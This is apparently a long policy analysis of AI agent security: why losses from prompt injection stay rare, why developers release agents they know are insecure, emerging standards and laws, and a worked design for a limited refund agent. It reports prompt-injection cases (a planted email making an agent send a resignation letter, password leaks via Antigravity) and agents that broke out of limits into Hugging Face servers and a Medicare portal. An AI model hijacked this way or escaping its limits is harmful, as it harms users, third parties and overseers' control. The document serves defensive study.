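Good defences probably prevent some losses, but they can't explain why the least protected users have also avoided them. If defences were the main reason losses are rare, there should be many attempted attacks but few successes, and people with poorly defended agents should be suffering losses. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded 91.4% of the time against Grok 4.5, yet PointGuard AI's tracker shows no wave of thefts from the users of weak models.

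Agents have more worth stealing now than when they could only browse. Coding agents often have access to cloud credentials, and the average purchase through Muse is above $200. But thieves may still do better with other attacks. Robbing one shopper through a planted web page might bring in a few hundred dollars, and the card company could reverse the charge, while one malicious package can collect passwords from thousands of machines.

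Victims may also fail to notice an attack, depending on what the attacker takes. Unauthorised payments appear on bank statements, so a large wave of thefts by hijacked shopping agents would be hard to hide. But if an attacker copies a client list, the owner still has the original, and the agent's logs may show only a normal search by an authorised user. OpenAI has far better records than most customers, yet it took about two months to discover that its own agent had entered the Medicare portal.

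Reporting rules fill only part of this gap. Help Net Security lists deadlines that range from four hours under the European Union's rules for financial firms to 15 days under a Californian law for developers of advanced models. A person whose personal agent leaks an inbox has no duty to report it, and may never learn that prompt injection was the cause. The scarcity of reported incidents is therefore fairly good evidence that agents have not lost people much money, but poor evidence that they have not leaked data.

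The explanation with the most direct support is that few criminals have tried. Both searches of the web found very little attempted theft, and most of it was crude. Google's explanation is that attackers consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and that prompt injection used to be difficult and often failed to make AI systems do anything useful. Criminals probably have the skill, since some already run their own agents, but they have had easier ways to steal.

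That protection could disappear without any new discovery. Researchers have already published working attacks, and agents become better targets as people connect more accounts to them. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication in the near future.

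## Why companies release agents they know to be insecure

The fourth premise in the case against agents is that developers know about these weaknesses and release agents anyway. Their own statements are good evidence of what they know, because they have little reason to exaggerate their products' flaws.

### What developers have said they know

Two months after launching Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, OpenAI acknowledged in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that Atlas's agent mode "expands the security threat surface". It also described an attack found in its own testing, in which an attacker sends the user an email containing planted instructions. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads that email and instead sends the user's chief executive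 a letter of resignation.

OpenAI had already retrained the agent against attacks of this kind, but its advice to users suggests that it thought a good deal of risk remained. It recommended staying logged out of websites where possible. It also advised against broad requests, such as asking the agent to read emails and "take whatever action is needed", although many people want an agent for such requests.

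Google's coding tool Antigravity is a case where specific flaws were known before release. Google based it on code licensed from the start-up Windsurf in a $2.4 billion deal. Rehberger had reported several security flaws to Windsurf in May 2025. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* (Rehberger, 2025) describes how he found many of the same flaws in Antigravity when Google released it that November. Planted text could make the agent run commands or leak a file of passwords, and the agent could use any connected tool without human approval.

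Google published a list of known issues as researchers sent in reports. Willison quoted the list on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Google acknowledged there that the agent was cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement". TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reports that Google also warned people about the risks when they first opened the tool, but recommended settings that let the agent act with little oversight.

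It is less clear what Google knew on the day of release. Rehberger guesses that the launch caught its security team a bit off guard. In a large company, one team may know about a flaw while another decides the release date. Google no longer had that excuse once it had published the list, but it kept distributing Antigravity while it worked on fixes (Willison, 2025).

Because the flaws were on the list, researchers could not earn a bug bounty (a payment for reporting a flaw) by reporting them again. Google (2023) had already applied the same rule to its other AI products, and Anthropic paid Ayush Paul nothing for the hole in Claude's web tool because its own staff had found it first. Companies pay bounties to learn about flaws, so they gain little by paying for reports of flaws they already know about. The exclusion is good evidence that Google knew about the flaws, but it does little to show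 that Google didn't care about them. In January 2026, the company Pillar Security reported a different flaw, which could be exploited even in Antigravity's Secure Mode. CyberScoop reports that Google fixed it 53 days later and paid a bounty.

Other companies' rules for reporting flaws vary. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies with AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a security flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that mentioned prompt injection, ten accepted reports of it and four ruled them out. Companies that rejected some kinds of AI report said, for example, that the behaviour was expected, that nobody could reproduce it consistently, or that they could not fix it directly. GitHub wrote that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off".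 This is close to the fourth premise, except that GitHub was describing risks it considered low.

The leading developers know that their agents are insecure, in the limited sense that attacks on them can succeed, and several have said so. They know much less about how much harm will follow, because that depends on attackers who have mostly not tried yet. A company can admit a weakness and still expect the losses to be small.

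### When release pays

A simple rule describes the company's choice. It releases an agent when

$$G > sL$$

where $G$ is what the company gains from releasing now, $L$ is the total expected loss from doing so, and $s$ is the share of that loss the company will bear. For everybody taken together, release is worthwhile only if

$$G + U > L$$

where $U$ is the benefit to users.

Suppose a company could release an agent today or spend three more months isolating it properly. Suppose also that releasing it today would earn the company an extra $40 million and save users time worth $30 million, but cause expected losses of $100 million.

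| | Gain | Share of the loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $40 million | $20 million | +$20 million |
| Users | $30 million | $25 million | +$5 million |
| Other people | $0 | $55 million | −$55 million |
| Total | $70 million | $100 million | −$30 million |

The company and its users both gain more than they lose, so neither has a financial reason to wait. The people who lose had no say in the decision. They might be clients whose details are in a hijacked mailbox, or a company like Hugging Face whose servers an agent breaks into. The company releasing the agent would wait if it had to bear more than 40% of the total loss.

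Anderson argued in the 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. His opening example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, which led to waves of fraud. American banks had less fraud even though they spent less on security.

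Anderson also repeated the economist Hal Varian's remark that people who would pay $100 to protect their own computers from viruses would not pay even $1 to stop those computers attacking somebody else's. Agent owners may well feel the same. They have a strong interest in keeping an agent from emptying their own bank account, but a much weaker one in keeping it from filling in forms on a stranger's website.

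The share $s$ also depends on whom people blame. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that this comparison shifts responsibility onto users. People can learn to spot a scam, but only the developer can repair a model that follows planted instructions. The comparison is fair as a forecast, since both problems will probably persist, but it is a poor guide to who should pay, because the user often never sees the planted text.

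### Racing a rival

Some of the company's gain may come from its competitors. If $25 million of the $40 million in the example were sales a rival would otherwise have made, society's total would fall from −$30 million to −$55 million, while the company's calculation would stay the same.

A company that releases its agent late can also lose more than a few months of sales. Someone who has connected their mailbox, calendar and payment card to one agent may not want to repeat the setup for another. Anderson thought that in markets like this, where early customers tend to stay, it was rational for a software company to ship first and get security right a couple of versions later.

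With two companies, the pressure can leave both worse off. Here are one company's profits, again with invented figures, and the rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $50 million | $20 million |
| Company releases now | $70 million | $35 million |

The company earns more by releasing now, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and each makes $35 million, although each would have made $50 million if both had waited.

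OpenAI unveiled Dots three weeks after Meta launched Muse. That timing is consistent with a race, but both products must have taken far longer than three weeks to build, and the dates don't show whether either company skipped security work to meet them.

### Why buyers don't pay for safer agents

Most customers can't tell which agent is safer, so competition does little to improve security. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what can happen in such a market. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they withdraw, the average car gets worse and the price falls further.

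The same could happen with agents. Suppose a secure agent is worth $30 a month to a buyer and costs $26 to provide, while an insecure one is worth $18 and costs $16. If half the agents are secure and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $24 for either. The secure agent's developer then loses at least $2 a month on every customer, so it leaves the market or cuts its security spending. Buyers are left with only insecure agents, although many would have paid $28 for a secure one.

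Little public information about agents' security was available at the end of 2025. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for documentation on eight safety topics, such as sandboxing and outside testing, for each of 30 prominent agents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information about third-party tests for 23 agents. According to the index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents that could act with the least supervision had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

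Unpublished tests may still exist, and a large customer can ask to see them in private. That might explain why the gaps were widest for agents sold to businesses. The index also predates Muse, Dots and the 2026 tests of Claude Code and Codex. Developers weren't much more forthcoming about performance, and published capability scores for only nine of the 30 agents. But customers can judge an agent's usefulness by using it for a week, which won't show them whether a competent attacker could get it to hand over their files.

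Akerlof's model fits agents imperfectly because a used-car seller knows the car's faults, while a developer may not know how well its agent will resist future attacks. A developer that overestimates its agent's security will underinvest in it even if customers would pay for more.

### Customers who prefer speed

Some customers understand the risk and accept it, partly for the sake of speed. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode make 25% more code changes, but that figure did not come from an experiment, and keen programmers may just have adopted auto mode sooner. The number of code changes is also a poor measure of their value. Still, even a small real gain would matter. A company with 100 programmers who each cost $200,000 a year spends $20 million on them, so a 5% gain is worth $1 million a year. Accepting any expected annual loss below that would make financial sense, especially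 if others would bear part of it.

Even Willison, who knows the dangers well, said in an October 2025 talk called "Living dangerously with Claude" that he got enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, though he was deeply worried about what this could lead to. Many Claude Code users have made a similar choice by switching off permission prompts.

A developer that forces strict limits on its users may lose them, so it has a reason to make protection optional, as OpenAI does with Lockdown Mode. Careful customers can then protect themselves, and everyone else keeps the features they want. But people are unlikely to look for the setting unless they already know they are at risk.

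By contrast, Anthropic made auto mode the default and stopped charging individual and Team customers for the extra computation it needs. It could do so without much resistance because auto mode interrupts people less than permission prompts do. Developers will probably be quick to adopt protections that also make agents more convenient. Limits that remove features will probably remain optional unless developers have another reason to require them.

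### How a risk comes to seem normal

The release rule assumes that a company estimates $L$ sensibly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, explained how an organisation can stop doing so without anybody deciding to take a bigger risk, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Schneier (2016), in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, quotes an account of it: "The more they do it, the more they get accustomed". People eventually stop noticing that they are breaking their own safety rules, though outsiders still find the behaviour shocking.

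A software team might begin with a rule that no agent may hold live passwords unless somebody approves each command. One busy week they make an exception, and nothing bad happens. A few months later the exception is normal practice, and the next exception loosens the rule further. The team comes to believe the risk is lower, even though it has not fallen.

Schneier was writing about computer security long before anyone sold agents, so the habit of releasing insecure products is not unique to AI companies. Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to AI in a December 2025 essay. Willison (2025) took up the idea because he had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic harm. Shostack (2026), in *Secure By Design roundup*, agreed that people are coming to accept AI defences that would be shocking in any other context.

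OpenAI's decisions to let its tests continue after repeated warnings, in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, fit the pattern well. But they became public because they ended badly. Staff at every large company presumably let work continue after many alarms that really are harmless, so one well-documented case can't show how common the problem is.

Normalisation is also hard to distinguish from learning. From the outside, a team that drops a rule because experience has shown it to be unnecessary looks just like one that has grown careless. One test is whether the team's evidence would have looked different if the risk were high. A year without thefts is weak evidence by this test, since few criminals have tried to hijack agents. Anthropic had better grounds for dropping most permission prompts, because it first compared the prompts with their replacement on the same dangerous commands.

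### What waiting would cost

Developers also have selfish reasons to care about security, since they have their own systems to protect and a bad enough breach could drive customers away. Many pay outsiders to find flaws, and Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the companies in their sample offered such bounties. Thirteen companies set separate prices for AI flaws, and nine of those paid more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity.

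OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker to test Atlas. The attacker writes hostile text, and a simulator returns a record of what the agent would do in response, including its private reasoning. The attacker uses this record to revise the text, and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI says this has uncovered attacks that steer the agent through dozens or even hundreds of steps, including methods that neither its human testers nor outside researchers had reported. This effort suggests that OpenAI cares about security, and Anthropic's decision to publish a test in which its agents beat OpenAI's suggests that customers do too.

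In the ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the number of people using Codex and ChatGPT Work more than tripled. There is no sign in this growth that customers punished the company, though they may have reasoned that the released products were safe. Business customers seem to have more influence. Anthropic kept auto mode optional for large organisations at first so that their administrators could review it.

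Delaying a release also delays its benefits. In the earlier example, waiting three months prevents $100 million of losses but gives up $70 million of benefits. If the losses were only $60 million, the delay would leave society $10 million worse off. Reported thefts through hijacked agents have been rare enough that the true figure could easily be on the lower side, although unnoticed leaks would raise it. A careful company that waits may also lose customers to a careless one. Some models are far easier to hijack than others, so total losses could rise if the more secure product were held back.

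Early use also teaches developers what to fix, and OpenAI plans to feed attacks it observes in the wild into its training. This is a good argument for releasing an agent to somebody, but a weaker one for releasing it to everybody. Suppose that a fault appears once in 10,000 sessions. The chance of seeing it at least once in 30,000 sessions is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 95\%$$

A trial with a few thousand regular users would probably reveal such a fault within weeks, and the damage would be limited to those users. A trial is less useful for finding weaknesses to deliberate attacks, because criminals may ignore an agent until it has enough users to be worth robbing. A small trial can go smoothly and still leave the developer unprepared for attacks after the full launch.

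### How law changes the calculation

The law can make developers bear a larger share of losses, or make it costly to mislead customers about security. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC had confirmed an investigation into possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

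An investigation can influence companies before it establishes whether they did anything wrong. If false claims about security become expensive, customers will have more reason to believe the claims that companies still make, which would ease the lemons problem. However, companies that fear customers' lawsuits more than the FTC might publish less about security. Admitting that prompt injection may never be solved helps defend a company against a charge of deception, but an injured customer's lawyer could use the admission to argue that the company knew of the danger.

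A more direct change is in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the worked example, other people bear $55 million of the loss. If they could recover a fraction $k$ of it from the company, the company would wait when

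$$20 + 55k > 40$$

which means when $k$ is above about 36%. Victims would not have to win every case, but they would have to win a good many, and somebody who never discovers that an agent leaked their data cannot sue at all. Developers would also argue that a hijacked agent's actions are the attacker's fault. The draft had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so it is unlikely to affect any release decision soon.

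The two companies in the table of profits would both do better if they agreed to wait, but rivals who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made such an agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

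Similar public statements are fairly weak evidence of a deal, and the companies have not stopped releasing agents. Even so, the suit gives executives a reason not to say publicly that they want more time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already share details of an attack without discussing release dates. If they all need more time before a launch, a government rule would be legally safer for them than an agreement among themselves, because each company could obey it without coordinating with the others.

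## What responsible deployment would require

A law, contract or insurance policy can make agents safer only if somebody has defined a safe enough deployment. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States proposed a definition in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. AI companies, standards bodies and researchers have proposed others, and they disagree most about how much an agent should do on its own.

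### The Five Eyes advice

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs.
- Design and configuration risks come from careless setup, such as software that checks an agent's permissions at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks come from what the agent does to reach its goal. For example, an agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
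- Structural risks come from the links between agents, tools and data, which let one failure spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can tell what caused an action, for example because several agents contributed to a wrong payment and each kept its own partial log.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, so that a service can refuse one agent without blocking the rest. Credentials should expire when the task ends. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents should be unable to alter logs, and any request to delete a log should need a person's approval. An organisation should give an agent little access at first, add more in stages, and withdraw it if the agent performs badly.

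Even with these controls, the agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. They are cautious partly because security tools for agents have gaps and standards are immature. Existing tests can also give different results after small changes in wording, and the agencies warn that such limitations can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

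The advice is sensible but hard to use. The agencies don't define "low-risk", and they list dozens of controls without ranking them, which is little help to a small company that can implement only five. The evidence on attacks and approvals suggests that limits on access, spending and outgoing data should come first, because they work even when the model fails, followed by ways to undo and stop the agent's actions. Some of the recommended controls are much weaker, such as having agents that read the same records check each other's outputs.

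### Who should do what

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, divides responsibility among five groups in its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Model developers train models to resist attacks and help other companies add safeguards. Deployers, the companies that offer agents to users, isolate the agents, restrict their access and monitor them. Merchants and other outside websites may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant.

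The remaining group is the companies that supply tools and the software around the model. The Forum defines this group but gives it no specific duties in that list, although it describes compromised tools as a major route of attack. Most of the other duties are worded as things companies "can" do, so the brief is more useful for showing who controls which part of an agent than for setting obligations.

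Sharing responsibility also makes it easier for each party to assume that another has dealt with a problem. If an email tricks an agent into forwarding private messages, the developer can blame the deployer for allowing unknown recipients, and the deployer can blame the user for connecting the mailbox. A better rule would assign each control to whoever can carry it out. Users can't retrain a model or inspect a connector's code, so their consent shouldn't excuse a developer or supplier who failed to do so.

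The agencies and the Forum agree that some limits should be placed outside the model, but they disagree about risky uses. The Forum thinks that skilled, risk-tolerant users may be able to use agents for sensitive or high-stakes work, and it repeatedly tells deployers to weigh security against usefulness. Its members sell agents, so they have a reason to favor this view, but security and usefulness can conflict. For example, withdrawing an agent's permission after each task works badly for a recurring job such as updating a calendar every day.

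### Checklists and unfinished standards

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 security researchers and practitioners. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* now includes it in a governance framework for AI. The ten risks are easier to understand when applied to one agent, such as one that answers a shop's customers and issues refunds:

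| OWASP risk | Example in a refund agent |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an email tells the agent to approve the claim |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent refunds $500 on a $50 order |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A customer gets the agent to open somebody else's order |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A malicious update to the email connector copies messages |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script attached to a complaint |
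| Memory and context poisoning | A false refund policy stays in the agent's memory |
| Insecure communication between agents | A forged message says that a manager has approved a refund |
| Cascading failures | One wrong delivery record leads several agents to refund thousands of orders |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident summary persuades an employee to approve a false claim |
| Rogue agents | The agent closes complaints unread to meet a target for response times |

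The security company Aikido notes that OWASP introduces a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This extends least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, to what it can decide. OWASP's list of ten risks is a good way to find gaps in a design, but it doesn't specify how strong each defence must be, so a company could address all ten risks weakly and still claim to have covered the list.

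NIST, the American standards institute, is working on more precise requirements. It already has a large catalogue of security controls, and it plans "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. It published the concept in August 2025. By 20 October 2026, the project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents. (American federal agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence" since a presidential order in September.)

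NIST's other work on agents is also at an early stage. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported the start of a wider programme in February. In late October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), part of a series of blog posts, was still setting out general principles for agents' identities. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The draft provides a useful shared vocabulary, but an auditor can't test an agent against it.

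In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems in general (ETSI, 2026). TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* reports that the standard contains 13 principles and covers five phases of a system's life. A speaker at ETSI's October conference presented it as a baseline for agents too. Companies can follow it voluntarily. Neither NIST nor ETSI has yet completed a standard specifically for agents.

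### A refund agent from start to finish

Until such a standard exists, each company has to work out its own limits. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to read customers' emails and issue refunds. In this invented example, the shop receives 100 refund requests a day, including 70 for $50 or less, which average $20.

This agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta because it reads strangers' emails, sees customers' orders and sends replies. The shop can't remove any of them without giving up the service, so it has to limit each one.

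A responsible deployment can start by limiting what the agent reads. People can forge a sender's address, so ordinary code first asks the customer to sign in and confirm which order the email concerns. The agent then receives only that email and order. It can't search the customer database, and it starts each case with an empty memory, so one hostile email can't affect the next customer. If the customer attaches a photo, a separate model with no tools looks at it and answers only "damaged", "undamaged" or "unclear".

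The agent never holds the shop's payment credentials. To make a refund, it sends a request to a small program called a refund service. This program sends money only to the original card, never refunds more than the customer paid, and refunds each item only once. It also limits the agent's own refunds to $2,000 in any 24 hours.

The refund service has to check these rules for every request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent whose software relies on earlier permission decisions. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool that the organisation added without a thorough review, uses the old permissions to reach customers' accounts, and then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

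The agent sends replies only to the address on the customer's account. It uses templates the shop wrote and has no web access. A hijacked agent could therefore reveal a customer's order only to that customer.

The shop also has to decide who approves each action, and how to undo it:

| Action | Who decides | How staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $50 | Agent | Cancel it within 24 hours |
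| Refund above $50 | Employee | Cancel it within 24 hours |
| Refuse a refund | Agent, but the customer can ask for a person | Reopen the case |
| Send a reply | Agent, using a template | Send a correction |
| Change an account or delete a record | Employee, since the agent has no tool for it | Restore a backup |

Staff can cancel refunds because the refund service waits 24 hours before sending the money. If an employee checks the queue at nine every weekday morning, they can stop any bad refund from the previous day. The weakness is the weekend. By Monday morning, refunds requested between Friday morning and Sunday morning have already gone out, and these could total $4,000:

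$$2 \text{ days} \times \$2{,}000 = \$4{,}000$$

The shop can close this gap by holding weekend refunds until Monday. Its maximum loss then depends on the refund service and the employee, not on the agent's good behaviour.

About 30 requests a day are for more than $50, and reviewing them at two minutes each takes an employee an hour. The employee should see the order, the amount and the customer's own words, because the agent's summary could make a customer's lie more convincing. The shop can occasionally insert a false request to check whether employees are still paying attention, much as Anthropic did in its study of permission prompts.

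The log should record the original email, the order data the agent received, the version of the model and its instructions, every tool call and result, and the name of anyone who approved a refund. A separate system should write the log so that the agent can't edit it. Logs full of customers' emails are a target for theft, so the shop should limit who can read them and delete them after a fixed period.

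To stop the agent, an employee presses a button that cancels its access to the refund service and outgoing email. This is more reliable than telling the agent to stop, because it might carry on. The system also cancels access automatically if refunds in one hour reach three times their usual level, or if many successful claims use similar wording. Customers' emails then go to employees, who answer more slowly but keep the service running.

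NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) includes, among its ten voluntary practices, verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The agencies wrote it mainly for developers that train and test advanced agents, and OpenAI's failed restart of its hacking tests in July shows why the practice matters. Before switching the agent back on, the shop should repeat the attack that caused the shutdown and try variations on it.

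A dishonest customer could still talk this agent into an undeserved refund on their own order. Human clerks fall for the same lies, but a wording that fools the agent once will probably work again, and customers can share it online. Forty false claims of $50 would use up the agent's daily limit. The loss would be affordable, but honest customers would then have to wait for an employee.

### When to raise the limits

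The shop should first run the agent on old emails with no live tools. It can then let the agent draft decisions for employees to approve, and later let it issue refunds of up to $20 without approval. Before each time it gives the agent more autonomy, the shop needs evidence about ordinary mistakes and separate evidence about attacks.

To measure how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, employees should check a random sample of its decisions. Complaints are a poor substitute, because customers seldom complain about receiving too much money. Suppose the shop's human clerks get 2% of refund decisions wrong, and the agent gets ten wrong in a sample of 1,000. The agent's measured error rate is 1%, and its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7%, which is still lower than the clerks' rate. Employees who check 20 decisions a day would need 50 working days to get through the sample.

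To test the agent against attacks, the shop should hire outsiders who know the design and can revise their methods. If they talk the agent into a few undeserved refunds, the shop can estimate the cost and decide whether to accept it. If they send money to a different card or read another customer's order, the refund service or the sign-in check has a flaw, and the shop should fix it before any customer uses the agent.

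The shop should also hold an unannounced drill in which somebody sends the system many fake claims at once, and measure how long employees take to notice and stop them. A company that needs three weeks should set its limits assuming an attack will last that long.

If all these results are good, the shop can raise one limit at a time, after working out what it could lose under the new limit if an attacker fully hijacked the agent. A new model, connector or set of instructions can change the agent's behaviour, so each requires new tests. Until those tests are complete, the shop should keep using the old version.

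A few months without a security incident should be treated as weak evidence that an agent is secure. So should a developer's results against a fixed list of attacks, which may look nothing like an attack written as an angry customer's email.

Operators should not deploy an agent, however well its model scores, if they cannot say how much damage it could do or cannot stop it quickly. The same applies to an agent that lets a stranger's text trigger a serious and irreversible action, such as deleting a hospital's only copy of its records, without an independent check. Operators should also be much stricter when the likely victims never agreed to the risk and cannot get compensation. By these tests, the shop's agent would become unacceptable if it could search the whole customer database and email anyone, even if it used the same model and made no more mistakes.

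### How much autonomy is too much

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control. They describe five levels of autonomy, ranging from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code on its own, without limits set by people. They oppose developing the highest level. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People prevented a disaster by checking the alert against other warning systems.

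The break-in at their own company more than a year later is probably the best evidence for their view, because the agents wrote code to escape the limits people had set. But the study of 1,053 testers found that human control can also be an illusion. Someone approving the hundredth command of the afternoon often has only the command to go on, without the independent evidence available to the people who averted disaster in 1980.

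Mitchell and her colleagues' objection is also narrower than their paper's title suggests. They could accept the refund agent, because it writes no code and works within fixed limits. They could also accept a coding agent in a properly closed sandbox, because the agent can't choose where it has effects. Their argument applies more strongly to a general agent that can install software, create accounts and find new tools for itself.

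The Five Eyes advice is stricter in practice for most companies. Read literally, it would forbid the refund agent, because customers' orders are personal data and the agent moves money. The shop could use an agent only to sort emails or perhaps draft replies. This seems too cautious when the shop could lose at most a few thousand dollars, but it is good advice for a shop that can't build a reliable refund service.

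Developers have taken nearly the opposite approach, releasing general agents with several layers of protection and letting customers choose what to connect. The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed limits alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness, so developers may add classifiers and other imperfect checks. These checks are worth having, but it is dangerous to use them to justify access that would be ruinous if they failed, because users who connect a mailbox, a payment card and a company's files rarely work out what an agent can do with all three.

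Some security managers worry that strict rules will push employees towards unapproved tools. Suppose, using invented figures, that an approved agent with firm limits causes expected losses of $100 per employee a year, and an unapproved one causes $1,000. If a ban leads more than 10% of employees to use the unapproved agent, it does more harm than approving the limited one for everybody. This is a good argument against banning agents outright, but a weaker one for loosening the approved agent's limits, since the company can also make that agent easier to use or block unapproved connectors from its systems.

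### What governments require

Most government measures aimed specifically at agents are not yet binding. The guidance from the Five Eyes agencies and the ten practices for handling incidents are advice, although a court might consider either when deciding whether a company had been careless.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement too. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. It had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

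These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the promises are modest. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are internal, so the companies may end up with six different sets. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". That wording fits the Medicare breach well but prompt injection less well, because a hijacked agent often misuses access its owner meant it to have. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force.

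Australia plans to go further. On 10 November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports, which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as break-ins by agents. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), however, says the government will make breach reporting compulsory.

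Such a rule would directly address OpenAI's 84-day delay and its complaint that companies had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The review also recommended exploring options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that new laws would start in 2027, so none of this bound OpenAI when its agent entered the portal.

The European Union already has binding laws that apply to agents, though it wrote them for broader purposes. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. Companies that use AI for high-risk purposes such as recruitment face stricter rules, which the EU planned to apply from August 2026. In November 2025,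 the Commission proposed delaying those rules by up to 16 months.

The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a shop in the EU would still have legal duties. Customers would have to know that they were dealing with an AI system. Data protection law would require the shop to secure their personal data and, if the agent leaked it, usually to tell the regulator within 72 hours of finding out. The shop can't report a leak it never notices, which is another reason to keep good logs.

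The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software that connects to other devices or networks, but it may not cover an agent that runs purely as a cloud service. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. It is unclear whether text that reliably hijacks a model counts as such a flaw. The Act's main requirements, including secure default settings, apply from December 2027.
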